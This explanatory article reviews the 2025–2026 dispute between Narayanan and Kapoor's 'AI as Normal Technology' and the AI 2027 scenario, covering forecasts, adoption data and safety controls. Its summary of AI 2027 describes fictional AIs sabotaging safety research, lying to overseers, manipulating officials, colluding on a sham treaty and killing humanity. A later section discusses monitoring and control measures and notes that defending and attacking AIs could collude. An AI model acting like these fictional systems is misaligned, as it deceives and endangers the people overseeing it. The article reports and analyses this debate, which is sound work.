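# "AI as Normal Technology" and the case against AI hype in 2025

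## What was AI 2027, and how did the press set its critics against it?

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that people will take decades to absorb and can govern by familiar means. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, set it out in an essay of that name in April 2025. The same month, five other writers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and far surpasses human ability before the end of 2027. Journalists soon treated the two texts as rival views of the future, and much of the 2025 argument over AI hype was framed the same way.

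A few terms recur throughout the dispute. A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the term is "deliberately vague". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every cognitive task. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this concept incoherent as usually stated. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

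### The scenario

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They worked forward one period at a time, asking what would most likely happen next. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which sets out to build AI that is good at AI research above all else.

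AI 2027 measures the effect with a "progress multiplier". If OpenBrain, with AI's help, improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would have in a week and a half without it, the multiplier is 1.5, which is the figure for early 2026. It reaches 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September, when a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes a week. By March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a model that writes code better than any human, but research goes only four times as fast because extra coders are little use while experiments wait for computing power. AI 2027 therefore allows for bottlenecks inside the laboratory, but predicts that AI labour will overcome them.

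In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the model then in use, which makes any later pause look like surrender. OpenBrain's training also stops producing the character the company wants. Trainers reward success at difficult tasks, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions they can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Agent-4, the September model, has a drive to succeed, learn and gain influence, and treats its written rules as an annoyance. Its monitors notice that it does better on some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been sabotaging the work. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and *AI 2027* splits into two endings at this point.

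In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins officials over with excellent advice, and the American military gives it a growing role in an arms build-up against China, whose own AI is no more trustworthy. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a system they design together replaces them both. The treaty is a sham, because the new system serves the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its factories, the system kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

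In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in outside researchers, catches the isolated copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the model down. It then builds weaker models that reason in readable English, so that staff can see any plotting. The government helps it regain its lead by giving it most of its American rivals' computing power. An apparently aligned superintelligence arrives in April 2028. A treaty with China and enormous wealth follow, and a very small group controls the AI.

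The authors wrote the race ending first, as the continuation they found most plausible, and then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. They recommend neither ending. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the race ending as the only realistic one. MIRI has long warned of extinction from AI.

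### The moving dates

The title *AI 2027* can be misread as giving the authors' median forecast. Lifland explained in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, meaning the date by which he thought the event had a 50% chance of happening. By publication, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year, but their medians were later. Later in 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave those medians, and newer ones that were further off, in a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the authors' research group, AI Futures Project, records that the dates then moved closer again.

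| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Later in 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around the turn of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

"Strong AGI" here means AI that matches top humans at virtually everything while being faster and cheaper. "Automated Coder" is an easier milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Because these milestones differ, the upper and lower halves of the table don't form a single series.

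Some newspapers misreported the first shift in the forecasts. The *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that this and similar articles contained substantial errors. In mid-2026 the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* brought the dates slightly closer still. It estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace; at 75 per cent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The project is grading its own work, and the score depends on which measures it includes. It also acknowledges misses, such as China not having merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario. The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the technology down.

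*AI 2040*, a second scenario from the *AI 2027* team, came out in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Kokotajlo described it to Lawfare as a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a prediction.

### The argument that everyone dies

The race ending dramatises an older argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI presented to a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

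1. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour scores well, and nobody can read from those numbers what the system will aim at.
2. A sufficiently capable system will pursue aims of some kind, and training of this sort will almost certainly leave it with aims its makers did not intend.
3. Nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more energy and raw material and with nobody able to interfere. The system would thus have reason to take what people need to live, and to stop them from building a rival.
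4. A superintelligence would win that contest, and people would get no second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when this will happen. Their argument is about what follows if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, so a delayed forecast doesn't weaken it. A critic has to refute one of its steps or show that nobody will build superintelligence that way. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the last step, denying that intelligence turns into power so easily.

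Other critics had different targets. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argued in *The AI Con* (May 2025) that "AI" is largely a sales pitch, and that predictions of doom help the pitch as much as predictions of paradise do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued that the industry's main method, making language models ever larger, was reaching its limits.

### The coverage

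*MIT Technology Review* covered the Princeton essay at the end of April 2025 and asked in its headline whether AI is "normal". James O'Donnell contrasted the essay with talk of superintelligence in general, and with proposals to control AI models the way governments control nuclear material. He found Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice boring by comparison and considered that a strength.

Lifland and Kapoor debated in public on 6 May at an event held by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a newsletter account of the event, they agreed that AGI would not come overnight, that companies should disclose more about what their models can do, and that governments should prepare for shocks to employment. Lifland conceded that Kapoor's forecast was plausible, though he thought continued rapid progress was much more likely.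 Kapoor expected many jobs to turn into checking and supervising AI, but Lifland thought that stage would be brief because AI would soon supervise AI better than people could.

At the end of May, Joshua Rothman explicitly paired Kokotajlo's scenario with the Princeton essay in a *New Yorker* article titled "Two Paths for A.I." He concluded that, whichever account is right, people can choose to stay passive or assert control.

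A week later Ethan Zuckerman published *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) in Prospect. He cast Kokotajlo as a prophet and Narayanan and Kapoor as the sober reply. He sided with the reply but objected to the word "normal", because it suggests that AI behaves in the understandable ways of earlier machines. His counterexample was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which for about a day that May had answered unrelated questions with claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. This is a fair point about the machines, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was about how societies adopt technology. Zuckerman also dated the bioweapon attack in AI 2027 to "the mid-2030s". The scenario puts it in the middle of 2030, so his error made the forecast look several years less aggressive than it was.

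In August the opinion pages of the *New York Times* took up the subject. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu contrasted Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI with China's readiness to use existing AI, and concluded that American companies were neglecting such uses. Schmidt was an unexpected ally for the "normal" side because he had co-written a strategy paper that spring calling for nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI. David Wallace-Wells described a public mood that had moved from dread of extinction towards the thought that AI might be fairly ordinary. Ezra Klein presented AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" as "two different visions of how these next years will unfold", then distanced himself from both. He worried about children who will grow up with constant access to AI systems, and about how fast everyone had come to treat these systems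 as normal.

*The Economist* followed in September, asking what would happen if AI were just a "normal" technology. Its article opened with a spectrum from runaway growth to human extinction, and presented Narayanan and Kapoor as the sober alternative to both.

Rothman, Zuckerman and Klein most clearly set one text against another; in the other pieces, the opponent is a mood or an industry. Neither Bender and Hanna nor Marcus filled the same role in this coverage as Narayanan and Kapoor, most likely because neither offered a matching picture of the future. Bender and Hanna treat believers in doom and believers in paradise as parts of one sales effort, which leaves no room for a polite exchange of forecasts, and Marcus argues about the limits of a technique. Narayanan and Kapoor's long, calm essay about the coming decades came out in the same month as the scenario, and editors probably found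 the pairing hard to resist.

### How far the two-sided framing fits

Narayanan and Kapoor disliked the role the press gave them, and they deny being sceptics. In September 2025 they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that "normal" had never meant mundane or predictable. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" if it had made clear enough that they opposed the idea of AI as an exception to history. Many readers had come round to their view that August because they were disappointed with GPT-5, OpenAI's new model. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that these readers might not have understood the thesis, which does not need AI to stop improving.

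Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis as the claim that a long causal chain separates a gain in AI's abilities from an effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They therefore reject the picture of a spectrum with themselves at one end and *AI 2027* at the other. The two sides disagree about what follows from a given ability, and that disagreement has no obvious midpoint. If they disagreed only about speed, a cautious reader could split the difference and expect superintelligence in, say, 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Kokotajlo's record as evidence that abilities are easier to predict than consequences. In 2021 he forecast the technology of the following years with remarkable accuracy but mostly got its social effects wrong, as he conceded to one of them on a podcast.

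The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), objected to having to choose between the two sides. He reduced their dispute to how fast AI will have widespread effects and whether it will have a hostile agenda. He traced the AI 2027 side to the mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined machines designing better machines in an "intelligence explosion", and to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that the human era would end in about thirty years. Farrell then proposed a third view. Markets and bureaucracies are also vast, impersonal systems that condense more knowledge than any person could hold. Markets turn it into prices, and bureaucracies turn it into categories and files. Both can crush individuals without intending anything. Language models condense written culture in a similar way. On this view, the questions to ask are how these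 models change relations between people, and who gains and loses as a result.

Farrell insists that his view is no compromise, and he is right that neither camp has much to say about it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large social effects but, as computer scientists, offer few specific arguments about which ones. Farrell's view is still closer to theirs than to AI 2027. He agrees that new technology spreads slowly, and attributes this to political fights over who will benefit. He acknowledges that his questions would hardly matter if the race ending came true, and that the social sciences, which ought to answer them, are not ready to. The computer scientist Ben Recht, whom Farrell quotes, was harsher, calling both "snake oil" and "normal technology" extremes that are "palatable for clicks".

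The supposed opponents agree on more than the press's version suggests. In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop in Washington where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. Carlini then drafted the joint statement, which lists eleven points of agreement, and Asterisk published it under the names of both camps.

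Its first and most important point is that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. Until then, the signatories write, people whose tasks AI takes over can usually move to other tasks, research will speed up but not explosively, and industries will hand work to AI only gradually. They add that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and deployed within the decade. They also forecast that AI may soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, but may still be unreliable in 2029 at a job as simple as booking a flight to Paris. They think strong AGI probably won't arrive before then, and that AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

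The two sides agree on policy more than the newspapers' portrayal of them as opponents would suggest. Both think that alignment is unsolved, that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They think the spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good. They also agree that a rapid, secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement could go so far.

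The agreement covers only the period before strong AGI, and the two sides disagree about when that period will end. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, once AI automates AI research, and they add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can produce strong AGI by enlarging its models, because a system would have to learn from long use in the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. They accept that if strong AGI did arrive within the decade, their framework would have failed or lost its use. This very large disagreement concerns what happens after the next few years, so it is hard to settle by watching the news. Both sides expected a year of impressive test scores and patchy adoption. The signatories acknowledge this difficulty and were trying to devise measurements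 that would help people tell early which of the two futures was coming.

The pairing has continued since these corrections. On 9 October 2026 Klein interviewed Narayanan for *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. The episode's description presents a choice between AI as an "alien mind", perhaps even a new species, and AI as something "more normal than that". It doesn't mention the 2027 scenario, but Narayanan still has to defend the same side of the argument.

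## Why would AI change the economy slowly if its abilities grow fast?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that the economy will change slowly because of what has to happen after a laboratory builds a better model. They made this case in the first part of their essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025. They call AI "normal technology" to describe present AI as a tool, to predict that its transformative effects will take decades, and to prescribe that people keep control of it, which they think requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They regard this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

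"AI as Normal Technology" argues that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so the speed of laboratory research affects them only indirectly. The paper says this argument is "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". A critic therefore has to show that the steps after laboratory research have become fast too.

### From invention to diffusion

The two borrowed their four-stage framework from the theory economists and sociologists use to explain how older technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrated the stages with the examples below.

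| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods that extend what AI can do | Large language models | Computing costs, herding around popular ideas, growing secrecy |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | A code editor with AI in it | Unreliability, costly errors, unwritten workplace knowledge |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use the product | Individuals making simple apps | The time it takes to change habits and learn the risks |
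| Diffusion | Use spreads and society reorganises around it | Extreme personalisation | Company structures, laws, social norms |

Innovation and diffusion reinforce each other. People discover a product's flaws by using it, developers fix them, and more people find it worth using. This process took several decades for electricity, computers and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most clearly about the innovation stage with those who expect one very general system to do everything out of the box. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced data that improved the driving further, but this took more than two decades because each round put real people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does reliably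 the "capability-reliability gap". Much of what a system would need to learn is also unwritten and differs between organisations, and privacy concerns stop firms from pooling it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor care less about the limits on invention, since their conclusion doesn't depend on them, but they suspect that AI research is worse at finding new ideas than its volume suggests. They point to an analysis of more than a billion citations, in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas have a harder time gaining attention in fields that publish more papers.

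### Hospitals, factories and the bar exam

"AI as Normal Technology" draws its main evidence on high-stakes uses from about 50 applications in which institutions use predictions about individuals to make decisions, such as who is likely to commit another crime. Most still ran on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why institutions might be cautious. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. That signal could help it score well in tests, but it isn't available when a hospital needs the tool to detect sepsis before doctors do.

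"AI as Normal Technology" uses electrification as its historical model. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line, and they then had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers. The comparison is suggestive, but a firm can adopt a chatbot without rebuilding its workplace. It may still have to rewrite its procedures, and it's unclear whether that will take as long.

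The bar exam shows why AI's test scores overstate its usefulness. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers. But the exam mostly rewards recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models are good at. Preparing a filing takes judgement, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about the result, so nobody can score it automatically. The tasks that would change the profession most if AI could do them are therefore the hardest to put in a benchmark. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer studies that give professionals AI tools and measure the results, which they say usually find modest gains.

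### Counting hours instead of users

"AI as Normal Technology" cites a survey that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If each hour of use yields about 25% more output, labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

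The same survey now runs regularly. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), a later version of the original study, put use at 45% of adults by late 2024, with 10% of employed people using it every workday. A year later, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by the same three economists, put use at 54.6%. The most recent figures on working hours are in *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

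| Measure | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Under the essay's assumption of 25% per hour, the gain would now be about 1.6 percentage points, nearly twice the top of its original range. The comparison is rough because the new series starts above that range. The time savings also come from a survey in which workers guess how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI.

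This trend could support either side, because less than two years of data is too little to show whether growth is linear or exponential. The share of AI-assisted work hours will reach half in about three decades if it keeps rising by the same amount each year, which is the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but in only seven or eight years if it keeps rising by the same percentage.

AI use has also reached most occupations without becoming standard for most tasks. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but under 3% of job tasks have at least half of the people who do them using it.

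### Do the cautious or the reckless set the pace?

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, published the fullest reply that summer, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters. A hospital that bought a sepsis predictor in the 2010s needed committee meetings, a contract, IT staff and training sessions, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT only has to type a question. Alexander, a doctor, cited one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People often use AI against their employers' policy, so institutional caution doesn't slow them much.

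He also rejected hours of use as a measure of AI's importance. Several news outlets had reported that an American tariff schedule closely matched the formula chatbots suggest. The government denied using AI to create the schedule, but if an official had, one short session would have affected world trade.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but availability is a poor measure of how many use it, for how long, or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey of doctors in which most respondents used AI but only about 12% used it for help with a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.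 That 12% is far below Alexander's 76%, which shows how much the result depends on what a survey counts as use.

The example of the thinking models is also evidence against slow adoption, because one product update removed a barrier that had looked like human inertia. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically.

Alexander makes a more fundamental objection to the speed limits. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, sometimes after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. If self-driving cars took twenty years, he argued, they learned inefficiently from their data, and research can improve that efficiency. He sees no reason for it to stop at the human level. This is a good reply to the claim that learning from the world must take decades, but it works less well against delays unrelated to learning, such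 as waiting for a regulator's approval.

Alexander's central argument is that the adopters who matter most in AI 2027 are the AI companies themselves, followed by the government and the military, rather than the wider economy. AI companies are lightly regulated and good at using AI, so they could improve their systems quickly while hospitals and law firms were still deciding whether to adopt it. Superintelligence could then help them overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies. Alexander was surprised that the essay said so little about self-improvement. It predicted that automated research would increase gradually rather than suddenly, and he agreed, but added that exponential growth is gradual too.

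Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had said little about recursive self-improvement because they thought it wouldn't lead to superintelligence. They argued that the bottlenecks are outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, and not for lack of skilled engineers. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if someone achieved self-improvement.

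### What would change Narayanan's mind

The theory is compatible with both slow and fast progress in the laboratory, so it needs some other test. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, pressed Narayanan for one in April 2025. In their published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, they agreed that it matters whether skills transfer. If a system trained on games, code and simulations could handle messy real tasks with little further practice, it wouldn't need years of learning on the job. Narayanan said such a system would count against his argument for a speed limit.

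Cotra then asked about a general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, sending emails and booking flights well enough that he would want to use it. "That would definitely be a big shift", he answered, and he would want to know how half a dozen barriers had been overcome within a year or two. Even an agent too slow and expensive to sell would impress him if it could reliably shop or plan a wedding, because he expects costs to fall.

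Her main worry resembled Alexander's. Full automation can't happen until even the most conservative employer adopts AI, but any one adopter could cause the first explosive consequence. AI companies might use their systems almost entirely to speed up their own research and neglect consumer products, which would be easier to build afterwards. The public would then encounter a far more capable system without having used weaker versions first. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to come from deployment. But he said that if companies' internal records showed AI systems acting as team leaders and moving significant sums of money, it would "substantially change" his views. Both wanted companies to disclose more about how they use AI internally.

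By Narayanan's own measure, the assistant had not arrived by July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) described tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had gained only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, which a firm could then safely give it, or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task. The benchmarks his team examined didn't distinguish between the two. He said that, for now, an agent could be any two of general-purpose, automated and fit for high-stakes use, but not all three. Narayanan is judging his own theory here, and he never said exactly how good the assistant would have to be.

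### The exception for a discontinuity

In the same keynote he said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. This is a weaker claim than the essay's, which applied however fast AI methods improved. In September 2025 he and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but ten months later he took companies' plans for it seriously and called it achievable in the laboratory.

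He still didn't think it would put everyone out of work. He argued that self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence are four different things, and that none implies another. A company might announce that its AI had built its own successor when the system had only tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that worked. That would fall far short of replacing the creativity of the worldwide research community. He expects early self-improvement to help most with speed and efficiency, which a computer can check, and much less with creativity, which nobody knows how to test. And even if AI designed excellent drugs, they would still have to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

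He thinks today's AI could transform the economy with no further improvement, once people have dealt with reliability, integration, regulation and unwritten knowledge. He expects that to take a couple of decades. So the condition in his keynote is mainly a hedge against surprise, and it leaves open how large a discontinuity would make him give up the framework.

### Software as the test case

Programmers took up AI faster than almost anyone, so the later bottlenecks should appear first in their work. Narayanan divides that work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something they can take responsibility for. He estimates that writing code was about a third of it. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the same team could produce at most one and a half times as much.

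Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the increase in coding activity from AI carries through to released software. They matched usage records with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The cumulative effect on coding activity was 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps and no increase in total usage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers would raise the ratio of AI to human work by only about 2.5%. An elasticity this low means that AI can't easily replace the human effort, so the extra code has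 to wait for people to do the rest of the work. The study is the strongest evidence so far for the essay's mechanism, although it describes only the tools available up to that time.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had demanded that output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code), double within a year. The company paid for unlimited AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice, but the company approached its target only in the tenth month. Output on old code hardly rose.

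Ten months is slow for an executive but extremely fast compared with electrification. The bottleneck also moved to human review. Each reviewer soon faced twice as many changes, and the company responded by letting automated review cover more of them than people did. The remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, but the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. It should worry Narayanan and Kapoor a little that the firm got past a human bottleneck within a year by giving the work to machines, with no loss of quality on that crude measure.

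Employment has changed less. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared industries in Europe and the United States. Industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth, though the economists don't claim that AI caused it, and they found no clear link between AI use and changes in employment. Averages for whole industries could easily hide losses in particular occupations. The essay had listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but Narayanan said in Seoul that their employment had stayed more or less stable.

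### Inside the laboratories

None of this addresses Alexander's main point, that AI companies would be the exception. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. OpenAI says that people are "still central to AI development".

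Alexander was right that diffusion barriers are weak inside such a company, since anyone who uses $23,000 worth of agents in a day has adopted them without much delay. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and finishing a half-day task is far from choosing a research direction. The agents also fall well short of the team leaders and buyers in Cotra's test. The figures measure how often agents finish their assignments, which doesn't show how much faster AI itself is improving, the number AI 2027 depends on.

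OpenAI's publication supplies some of the openness that Cotra and Narayanan had asked for. One of the staff behind it gave a reason for this openness similar to Cotra's, saying that self-improvement could soon matter more to AI's abilities than anything else and that, by default, only a few laboratories will see it happening. *Research acceleration: the view inside OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement.

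## Can ordinary safety measures keep advanced AI under human control?

Slow adoption would give people time to react to AI, but that time would be little help if they couldn't control a very capable system. In the later parts of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people won't necessarily lose control of AI as it becomes more capable. They treat this argument as separate from the one about the economy.

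### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that discussions of advanced AI should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Writers on superintelligence often rank species by intelligence, with a future AI far above humans, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure different species on one scale. They point out that modern people differ little in biology from their prehistoric ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They count AI among those tools, so they compare it with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be the more intelligent of the two.

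Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of superintelligence as a chain in which more capable systems gain more power and powerful systems then escape control. Safety researchers who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they work on alignment so that a powerful system will at least not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on keeping power from capable systems. In their 2025 restatement, they wrote that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it.

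Limits on AI that depend on people to maintain them will fail if people stop doing so. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, officials willingly give the AI much of its power.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial pressure to keep companies from deploying poorly controlled AI, since it makes too many errors to be worth using. In self-driving cars, they note, Waymo was the most cautious of four companies and now leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that this pressure was weak in social media. Nobody could easily trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm, so companies lost little by neglecting safety, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, which is less reassuring than their general tone.

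Scott Alexander, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, thought the attack on the word "intelligence" confused matters. He cited a half-serious 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, so it's unclear whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet plainly is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. Alexander is right about the word, though he wasn't sure how much it mattered. Whatever the ability is called, the question remains whether having a great deal of it leads to power.

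### The safeguards, and what they leave out

Most of the proposed safeguards come from older branches of engineering. Auditors test a system before people use it and periodically afterwards. Monitoring alerts staff when the system behaves unexpectedly. Fail-safes return it to a harmless state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set threshold. Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets only the data and tools its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI monitor a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because the reviewer either starts approving decisions without scrutiny or loses out to a less careful competitor.

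"AI as Normal Technology" gives alignment a smaller role, particularly against deliberate misuse. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, which tricks people into giving up their passwords. To stop the thief, the model would have to refuse both requests, which would make it useless. Spam filters and browser warnings catch the fraud after the email is sent, no matter who wrote it.

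Alexander agreed that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system gives people the time they need to save humanity. But he doubted that controls would work against much more capable AI. Good passwords can protect an ordinary company, but not one that Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, wants to attack. Spy agencies therefore check the loyalty of their staff as well as the security of their computers, and alignment researchers want to check AI's loyalty in roughly the same way. He added that defensive AI is no protection if it is misaligned too, since the attacking and defending systems could make a deal.

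Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. This is probably the largest gap in the essay. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power stations, which countries didn't race to build because the harm from a badly run reactor falls mostly on the country that runs it. Countries did race to build nuclear weapons, so by the same analogy the essay leaves out the kind of AI most likely to set off a race. Alexander replied that the American military depends on the same AI companies as everyone else. The Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A government that wants the best military AI has a reason to regulate those companies' civilian work lightly too, so military AI can't be excluded so neatly.

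### Is catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk?

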